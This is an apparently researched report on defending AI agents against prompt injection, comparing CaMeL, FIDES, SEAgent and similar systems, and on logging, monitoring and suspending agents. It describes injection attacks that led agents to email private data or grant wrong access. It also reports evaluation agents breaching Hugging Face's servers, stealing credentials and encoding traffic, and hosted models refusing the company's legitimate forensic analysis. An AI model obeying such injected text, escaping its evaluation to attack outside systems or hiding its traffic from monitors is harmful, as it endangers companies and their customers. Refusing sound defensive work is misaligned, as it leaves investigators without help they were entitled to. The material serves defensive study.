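*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded (0.14%), and 17 of those were against one model. But CaMeL completed just 24.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% for undefended agents, and used 93,700 tokens per run instead of 28,000. Many of the programs the models wrote didn't run, including 68% of those from one model. Within the Gemma 4 family, failures of this kind fell from 22.9% with the smallest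 model to 3.3% with the largest, so CaMeL would probably reduce task completion less with today's best models.

*Kairos* (2026) also reran AgentDojo with CaMeL's policies enforced. CaMeL let 0.4% of attacks through and completed 40.4% of ordinary tasks. With the same model, Progent let 5.4% through and completed 82.1%. CaMeL's extra token use also depends on the model. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL with GPT-4o needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task.

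CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave a coordinating agent, a database agent and a messaging agent each their own copy of CaMeL. The first two treated text planted in the database as data. The coordinating agent then included that text in a request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as an instruction from its user and emailed private data to an outsider.

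The repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Although the last two results are close, only multi-CaMeL fixes the flaw that the database attack exploited.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that click and type on a screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for many possible situations. Its programs averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo tasks. The adapted agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use. Misleading content on the screen could still steer an agent into a branch of its program that suited the attacker.

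### FIDES: checking labels at every call

FIDES, a Microsoft system by Costa and colleagues, lets the model choose one tool call at a time. If a tool returns data that would make the conversation less trusted, FIDES hides the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a second model process it. If the model opens the variable, the conversation takes on the data's labels, and FIDES may refuse later calls.

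FIDES can also limit the second model to a yes or no answer to a question from the planning model, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A company can let that answer influence later calls because one bit is too small to hold an injected instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks had succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. With the policies off, 21 succeeded, because the model could open a variable and then make any call. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed when there was no attack:

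| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables let the agent complete some of the tasks that label checks had prevented, except in travel, where the policies already allowed most calls and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Querying the second model takes extra time and tokens, and Costa and colleagues had not tried to reduce either.

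Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature in May 2026 (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). GitHub's MCP server can now also label its results, marking a public issue as untrusted and a private repository's files as private. If an agent's host enforces the matching policy, the agent can't post publicly after reading both. That restriction would have stopped Invariant's attack. Support in GitHub's own command-line agent is still experimental and covers only some tools.

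### SEAgent and IsolateGPT

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control, in which central rules determine which actions are allowed and no agent can exempt itself. SEAgent builds a graph of each request, with users, agents, tools and document databases as nodes and arrows showing where information has passed between them. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks whether the call would complete a forbidden path.

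One SEAgent rule blocks any path from unfiltered outside content to a tool that makes a moderately or highly sensitive change. The rule also covers paths that pass through several agents, so SEAgent can catch one agent getting another to act for it. In a case study, it stopped an untrusted browser agent from getting a smart-lock agent to open a door.

SEAgent labels whole tools rather than individual pieces of data. Another of its standard rules blocks all email after a tool has returned highly sensitive personal data. If the company labeled its customer database as a source of such data, the assistant couldn't send the summary to the colleague either. The company could add an exception for its own email domain, but that would let any employee receive the record, including those not allowed to read it.

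With correct labels, SEAgent stopped every attack in two injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, 39.1% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent. Ji and colleagues measured ordinary tasks on a different benchmark, API-Bank, where SEAgent got 68.3% right and the undefended agent 73.0%. SEAgent also used about a third more text tokens there. API-Bank doesn't measure how often the rules would block an assistant whose job is to answer outsiders' emails.

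IsolateGPT separates connected applications instead of tracking data between them. Each tool has its own model in an isolated compartment, and a central model plans the task and assigns the parts. If a compartment calls a tool outside the plan, IsolateGPT treats the call as a possible attack. In Ji and colleagues' tests, 0.8% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. But when the central model read poisoned documents, between 43% and 55% of attacks succeeded, depending on the type of harm, because the central model was not isolated. IsolateGPT also wrongly flagged up to 18% of ordinary tasks.

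The main results for CaMeL, FIDES and SEAgent come from different models and tasks, so they don't rank the systems:

| System | Where it enforces its rules | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | In the interpreter that runs the plan | 0.14% on AgentDojo | 24.9%, against 59.4% undefended | 3.3 times the text tokens |
| FIDES | In the agent's loop, before each call | None on AgentDojo | 41–59%, against 70–99% undefended | Extra model calls |
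| SEAgent | In a monitor across all agents and tools | None on AgentDojo | 68.3% on API-Bank, against 73.0% undefended | About a third more text tokens |

### Proofs and measurements

The attack rates in the table are measurements, and AgentDojo's standard attack has become a weak test. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that two 2026 models resisted all 20 attempts in its banking tasks without any defence. When no attacks succeed against such a model with a defence in place, the defence may not be the reason.

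Costa and colleagues also show formally that tracking can enforce "explicit secrecy", which means that the agent never directly copies secret data to a place where an unauthorised person can see it. This guarantee holds however an attacker words an email. It applies to a simplified agent loop with a model that always gives the same output for the same input, and it requires correct labels and trustworthy tool descriptions.

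Peters-Gill and colleagues show formally that a system lacks control-flow integrity if one of its agents calls another and some tool returns untrusted data, even if each agent has control-flow integrity on its own. The result depends on a mild assumption about what users may ask.

### Leaks through the choice and timing of calls

Explicit secrecy doesn't cover what an observer can infer from an agent's behaviour. Suppose the assistant emails a supplier only if a client's debt exceeds a certain amount. The email may contain nothing from the client's record, but the supplier can infer from its arrival that the debt is above that amount. One such choice reveals at most one bit, but ten could distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. Costa and colleagues exclude these implicit flows, along with leaks through timing, because blocking them would stop an agent from sending almost anything after it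 read a secret.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES with NeuroTaint, a tracker designed to find indirect influence as well. In 40 cases where data influenced an action through the agent's decisions, FIDES missed 23 and NeuroTaint missed three. Of 140 cases where no data had flowed, FIDES raised a false alarm in 94 and NeuroTaint in one. But in 14 harder cases with several sources or overlapping topics, NeuroTaint raised a false alarm every time, while FIDES did so in nine.

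Even a refused call can leak information, because the agent learns that the software blocked it, and the agent's next action may reflect this. *Causality Laundering* (2026) proposes recording refused calls in the flow graph so that the software can also check later calls that may depend on them.

### Wrong or missing labels

A label check works only if the labels are correct. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has no list of the fields attackers will use, so it has to work out, for example, whether customers can write in a database's notes field.

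In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a tool without labels counts as trusted and public. If the sales company forgets to label its database tool, the software treats an attacker's text as trusted and a confidential record as public. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted and private would be safer, but the assistant would refuse more legitimate calls until someone had labelled every tool.

Agents can also lose labels when they summarise old conversations or merge stored memories. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which, for 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, merging memories removed the limits on how an agent could use a source. Storing a label with each memory prevented the resulting unauthorised actions. Labels can instead spread too far, as when one untrusted email makes a summary of a month's work untrusted. Summarising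 trusted and untrusted material separately avoids this.

### When a user overrides a label

A salesperson sometimes has good reason to send a record to someone who isn't on its list of permitted readers, such as an outside auditor. Allowing this is called declassification. FIDES can permit it automatically when no untrusted text has influenced the call, on the assumption that the user meant to share the data. This prevents a stranger's email from triggering the exception, but a salesperson can still name the wrong auditor.

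A user can also endorse untrusted data, which makes it trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an emailed to-do list with ten tasks. If the user endorses the email once, the agent can do all ten without asking for approval each time. The paper's agent, PRUDENTIA, adds this option to FIDES and tells the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 versus 36.8 across the benchmark) but completed slightly fewer tasks.

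Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop a call caused by an injection. This may be optimistic, since Yan's participants approved many actions nobody had requested. Endorsement also makes a mistake more serious, because if the to-do list contains a hidden eleventh task, the user's single approval makes that task as trusted as the others. PRUDENTIA offers no similar blanket approval for sharing secrets, because whether sharing is appropriate usually depends on the particular call.

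### Harm that moves no secret

A list of readers can't prevent a deletion, because deleting a record sends it to nobody. The trust label helps if a stranger's email prompted the deletion. It wouldn't have stopped Cursor's agent from deleting PocketOS's database, because no attacker was involved.

Injected text can also change what an agent tells its user. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make the second model return an empty summary. The person covering the salesperson's holiday might then miss an urgent order, even though every call was permitted. FIDES and PRUDENTIA also treat tool descriptions as trusted, so they don't protect against tool poisoning.

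### Tasks that depend on an outsider's text

In some tasks, the agent can't choose its next step without reading untrusted content. Costa and colleagues put 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks in this group, but about 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file. If the model opens the file, FIDES blocks the payment, even if the file is genuine.

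A fixed plan doesn't solve this, because the attacker can supply one of its values. In a scenario from Ji and colleagues, a homeowner asked a CaMeL agent to give his daughter access to the house, using an ID from a recent message. Injected text in the message replaced her ID with another person's. CaMeL made exactly the calls it had planned, but gave access to the wrong person. A policy that required a trusted ID would have prevented this, but it would also have refused the daughter's real ID.

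The alternative is to ask the user. Xu and colleagues built CapLite, which lets an agent change something only if the recipient, amount or object appears in the user's request, or if the user confirms it. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite used 17,100 text tokens per run, fewer than the undefended agent. It completed 28.1% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than CaMeL, even though nobody answered its questions in the test and each unanswered question counted as a failure. CapLite does not restrict the text of a message, so an agent could still put one client's data in an email to another client the salesperson had named.

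For the sales assistant, combining these checks would allow many routine replies. The host can take the client's address from the database and list the client as a reader of their own record, so the assistant can answer a question about an order without approval. If the client asks to have the invoice sent to a new address, that address appears only in the client's email, so the salesperson has to confirm it, preferably by calling the number already on file.

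## What can monitoring detect, and how quickly?

Label checks in the host application can't stop a thief from using a stolen token elsewhere, and a hijacked assistant can do harm with calls that pass every check. In both cases, the company must notice the misuse in records of the calls, then stop the agent or revoke its credential before the damage grows.

### What to record for each call

Suppose the sales assistant emails a client's record to an outside address. An investigator would need these facts about the call, along with its time:

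| Field | Example | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| User | The salesperson | Whose request the agent was working on |
| Agent | The sales assistant | Which program to stop |
| Credential identifier | A reference number for the mail token | Which token to revoke |
| Tool | Send mail | What the agent tried to do |
| Arguments, or a digest of them | Recipient and message | Where the data went |
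| Result | Sent | Whether the call succeeded |
| Policy decision | Allowed under the stored-address rule | Which check let the call through |
| Linking identifier | One number for the whole task | Which other calls belong to the task |

The log should hold a reference number for the token, not the token itself, because attackers search logs for credentials. The host creates a linking identifier when a task starts and sends it with every request. If the mail service and the database both record this identifier, an investigator can match an email to the database query that supplied its contents.

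Many agents' logs lack some of these fields. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that ran recorded agent sessions through a monitor with rules about the order of events. The records rarely included approvals and never included times. The monitor caught most attack chains but also flagged 29.3% of harmless sessions, because it lacked the data to determine whether anyone had approved a risky action.

The host should write the log, because a hijacked model may misreport what it did. The agent must also be unable to edit the log. Each record can include a digest of the previous one, so that deleting or changing a record produces a mismatch.

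### Shared accounts and forwarded tokens

The 300 salespeople share the assistant's database account, so the database logs the same caller for all of them. The linking identifier distinguishes them only for calls that come through the host. A thief who calls the database directly sends no identifier or makes one up. The company can still find those calls by comparing the two logs, because the thief's queries appear in the database's log but not in the host's.

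If an MCP server forwards the assistant's token to another API, which the protocol forbids, an investigator can't tell from the API's log whether the assistant or the server made the call, and may stop the wrong one. A token obtained through token exchange can identify both.

### The privacy cost of full arguments

When an agent sends an email through a tool, the call's arguments include the whole message. A company that logs these arguments and keeps them for a year has a second copy of much of its staff's correspondence, which can be read by anyone with access to the log, including someone who steals it.

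A company could store digests of its assistant's messages instead of the full text. A digest is a short value computed from the text, and nobody can reverse the computation. An investigator can use it to confirm that the assistant sent a particular document, but not to discover what an unknown message said. Changing one character produces a completely different digest, so the method also misses edited copies. After a theft, a company with only digests may have to warn every customer because it can't tell whose records were stolen.

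Digests protect short, predictable values poorly. Someone with the log could compute the digest of every possible phone number and look for matches. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest using a secret key to compute digests of fixed identifiers, and keeping any full text that reviewers need in an encrypted or restricted store.

Logging API calls takes little storage. At 512 bytes per record, a figure taken from an existing logging system, 1 million calls a day would produce about half a gigabyte. Agents that work from screenshots need far more storage because the company has to keep the images, which take up hundreds of megabytes or more for a run of 1,000 steps.

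### Following text through an agent's memory

A log of tool calls can miss the start of an attack. An AI assistant might save a summary of a stranger's email on Monday, and that summary might lead it to email the stranger a client's record on Tuesday. Tuesday's log would show the outgoing email, but nothing in it would link that email to Monday's summary.

Shah and Kathrotia's remedy is state-transfer auditing, in which the host writes a record whenever information moves between the model's context, the conversation history, the agent's long-term memory and the outside world. They list eight such transfers, including reading a tool's result, saving a memory, shortening a long conversation and handing work to another agent. Each record identifies the input and output, with digests and trust labels for both. An investigator could start from Tuesday's email and follow the identifiers back through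 the saved summary to the stranger's message.

The records also show how many times the agent has used each approval. If a salesperson approves one refund and the agent crashes and tries again, it might pay the refund twice on the same approval.

Shah and Kathrotia built a version of the system and tested it on 240 multi-step runs, half of them harmless and half with a planted fault, such as an injected instruction or a reused approval:

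| Records available | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard activity trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| State transfers, fixed checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| State transfers, full system | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The full system also uses a model to catch summaries whose rewording loses one of the user's instructions. Without the identifiers linking each record to the next, the system traced only 48.3% of faults to the right step. The fixed checks and logging typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond per transfer.

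The comparison favours the new system because its designers chose faults that arise in the transfers it records. It shows that tool-call logs miss such faults, but does not measure how often they occur in real use. Shah and Kathrotia say the system still needs broader tests with live agents. The absence of false alarms in 120 harmless runs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a system that wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 120.

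### Rules, unusual sequences and decoys

The simplest detector is a fixed rule. The sales company could raise an alert when someone uses the database token from outside its own network, or when the assistant exports records and then writes to a new recipient. Staff can understand such a rule and predict its behavior, but it only finds patterns that someone thought of. In research that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the same rules covered many attacks on some models and few on others. They worked well where the attacks fell into a few recurring patterns.

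Anomaly detection instead compares calls with an agent's usual behaviour. The assistant normally searches the mail, reads a record and writes a reply, so 400 records read in a row would stand out even if nobody had written a rule about it. A salesperson's first mailing to 5,000 customers would stand out too. Agents are harder to judge than ordinary programs because they may choose different calls for the same request. A thief who reads a record every few minutes may also look like a busy salesperson.

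A decoy credential is a fake key left where a thief might look, such as the fake AWS credentials that hrbrmstr planted. No legitimate program needs it, so any attempt to use it is suspicious and false alarms should be rare. The company's own agent might find the key and try it, but the company would want to know about that too. A decoy doesn't reveal a hijacked assistant that uses only its own tokens. A fake customer record in the database can help detect that if the company monitors the record's email address. Any mail sent there suggests that someone has taken the customer list, although by then the data is already gone.

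Language models can sort the alerts from the other methods. A model can read several minor alerts from different systems and recognise that they may belong to one intrusion. But attackers can write some of the text in the logs. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which crafted requests left misleading entries in monitoring data and led agents to compromise the computer systems they managed. Cleaning the data before the agents read it blocked the attacks. A company can also limit the harm by giving the sorting model read-only access, so that a successful injection can only hide or invent an alert.

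### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents make 1 million calls a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector flags 99% of malicious calls and 0.1% of legitimate ones.

- True alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

About 1% of the alerts are real (9.9 out of 1,010). Prophet Security's *The Hugging Face Breach* estimates that an analyst can fully investigate 20 to 30 alerts in a shift, so this company would need 34 to 51 analyst shifts every day to investigate them all.

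When attacks are rare, reducing the false-alarm rate matters much more than catching the last 1% of malicious calls. A detector that caught every malicious call would add one true alert every ten days. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001% would leave ten false alerts a day, and about half of all alerts would be true.

Combining alerts can achieve a similar reduction with the same detector. Suppose the million calls belong to 20,000 tasks of 50 calls each, and all ten malicious calls occur in one task. If false alarms strike at random, the number of harmless tasks that trigger an alert depends on how many suspicious calls the company waits for:

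| Suspicious calls needed in one task | Harmless tasks flagged per day |
|---|---|
| One | 976 |
| Two | 24 |
| Three | 0.4 |

The malicious task almost certainly sets off at least three alarms. But real false alarms aren't randomly distributed. An unusual but legitimate task may set off several at once, so the true numbers in the lower rows would be higher. An attacker can also spread the calls over many tasks so that none reaches three alarms. If the first suspicious call exports the database, waiting for a third won't prevent the loss.

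### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that AI agents had run code on the company's servers, collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. OpenAI (2026) later identified the agents as its own and said they came from an internal evaluation.

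According to the disclosure, several signals together revealed the intrusion, and a language model that sorted security data helped to find it. Hugging Face's technical report of 27 July was more critical. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their severity as they should have, and the signals were not connected in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

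Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident for the industry, reports in a post for SANS, a security training organisation, that each of the agents' first probes was too weak a signal for staff to have escalated it. The post-mortem recommends planting many more decoys, because agents cannot easily distinguish them from real credentials and systems. Fixed rules might also have helped. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, says its existing rules cover the kinds of behaviour involved, such as collecting credentials and moving between systems. But Elastic published this after the incident, and the existence of such rules does not show that they would have brought a quicker response.

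The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists signs of an automated attacker, including parallel and repeated actions. Those signs are less useful to a company whose own agents routinely act the same way.

Hugging Face then used language models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, rather than the days it would normally have expected. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran the model on its own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs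 outside the company.

The safeguards had a purpose, since an attacker could request the same analysis while claiming to be an investigator. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advises companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access through a programme for trusted security users. Joining such a programme before an incident is another way to avoid the problem.

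The final count was about 17,600 actions recorded between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it recovered them by retrieving the agents' own logs from an outside machine they had used and matching these with its platform's records. Few victims will be able to get an attacker's logs.

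A simple search can miss a great deal even when the records are good. The agents had encoded their traffic, and according to noze, a plain scan of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets found after decoding. Revoking only those credentials would have left the rest valid. Lee writes that the logs also contained harmless code from the agents' test that looked just like hidden attack software, so Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

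OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an alert on 27 June about unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to an evaluation, and the people on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The compromise of Hugging Face's live systems followed on 11–13 July. On 19 July, another alert flagged unusual identity-related API calls. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials.

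OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The June alert concerned an earlier run, so stopping that run might not have prevented the July intrusion. The detector worked and people reached the right system, but they misjudged how serious the activity was, and a more sensitive detector would not have corrected that. Many of the research workloads also shared one credential for an internal service, so a log of that credential's use was not enough to identify the agent responsible.

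### How much an attacker can do first

At Hugging Face, the agents went from their first foothold to full control of some servers in 4 hours and 53 minutes, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). They kept working until 13 July, about two days after they first compromised the live systems. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* reports a faster intrusion on 10 May 2026, observed by the security company Sysdig, in which an AI agent stole a database less than an hour after entry. A team that starts work on an alert the next morning would be too late to prevent either the server takeover or the database theft.

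Even a quick human response may not save the sales company's database, since a thief with a stolen token can copy all one million records in about eight minutes. The loss depends on when the company cuts the token off:

| Token stops working after | Records copied |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 60,000 |
| 1 minute | 160,000 |
| 5 minutes | 640,000 |

Someone who gets a message within two minutes and needs ten more to open a laptop, read the alert and find the right token can't prevent this theft. With the stricter rate limit that counts rows, the thief would have only 2,720 records after those twelve minutes, so slowing exports gives people time to act on an alert.

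### Automatic suspension and its false alarms

When people can't respond in time, software can automatically suspend an agent or its credential if an alert meets set conditions, and a person can review the decision afterwards.

The right response depends on who is making the calls. If the assistant is following instructions planted in an email, the host can stop the task. If a thief has the token, stopping the assistant won't end the calls, and the company has to revoke the token. Revocation may not take effect until the token expires. A company that can't tell which case it faces should stop the task and revoke the token.

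Suspension is easier to undo than revocation. The host can resume a suspended task with a click, but users may have to reconnect their accounts after a revocation, as Composio's customers did. It therefore makes sense to suspend a task on fairly weak evidence and wait for stronger evidence, such as the use of a decoy credential, before revoking access.

False alarms limit how freely a company can suspend tasks in response to alerts. With the detector from the earlier example, suspending a task at its first alert would interrupt 976 harmless tasks a day, or almost one in twenty. Staff who lose work this way may press for exceptions or bypass the system.

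Automatic suspension can be worthwhile even when most alerts are false. If each false alarm costs $10 in lost time and there are 100 of them for every real alert, suspension is worthwhile when it prevents more than $1,000 of damage per real alert. The theft of a customer database could easily cost far more than that, but a mistaken calendar entry would not.

The company can therefore limit automatic suspension to its most dangerous calls. If 2,000 of the million daily calls are exports, a 0.1% false-alarm rate would interrupt about two of them a day, and a person could review both.

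An attacker can also cause false alarms deliberately. If an email with certain wording gets the assistant suspended, a stranger can send it to all 300 salespeople and leave them without assistants for the morning. Suspending only the task that involves the suspicious email would let the assistants continue their other work.

A person will still need to make some decisions, such as whether to shut down every agent in the company. Lee's summary of the post-mortem recommends giving each agent a named human owner and deciding in advance who may shut it down. The attack on Hugging Face's live systems began on a Saturday, when the person on call may be unable to reach a manager.
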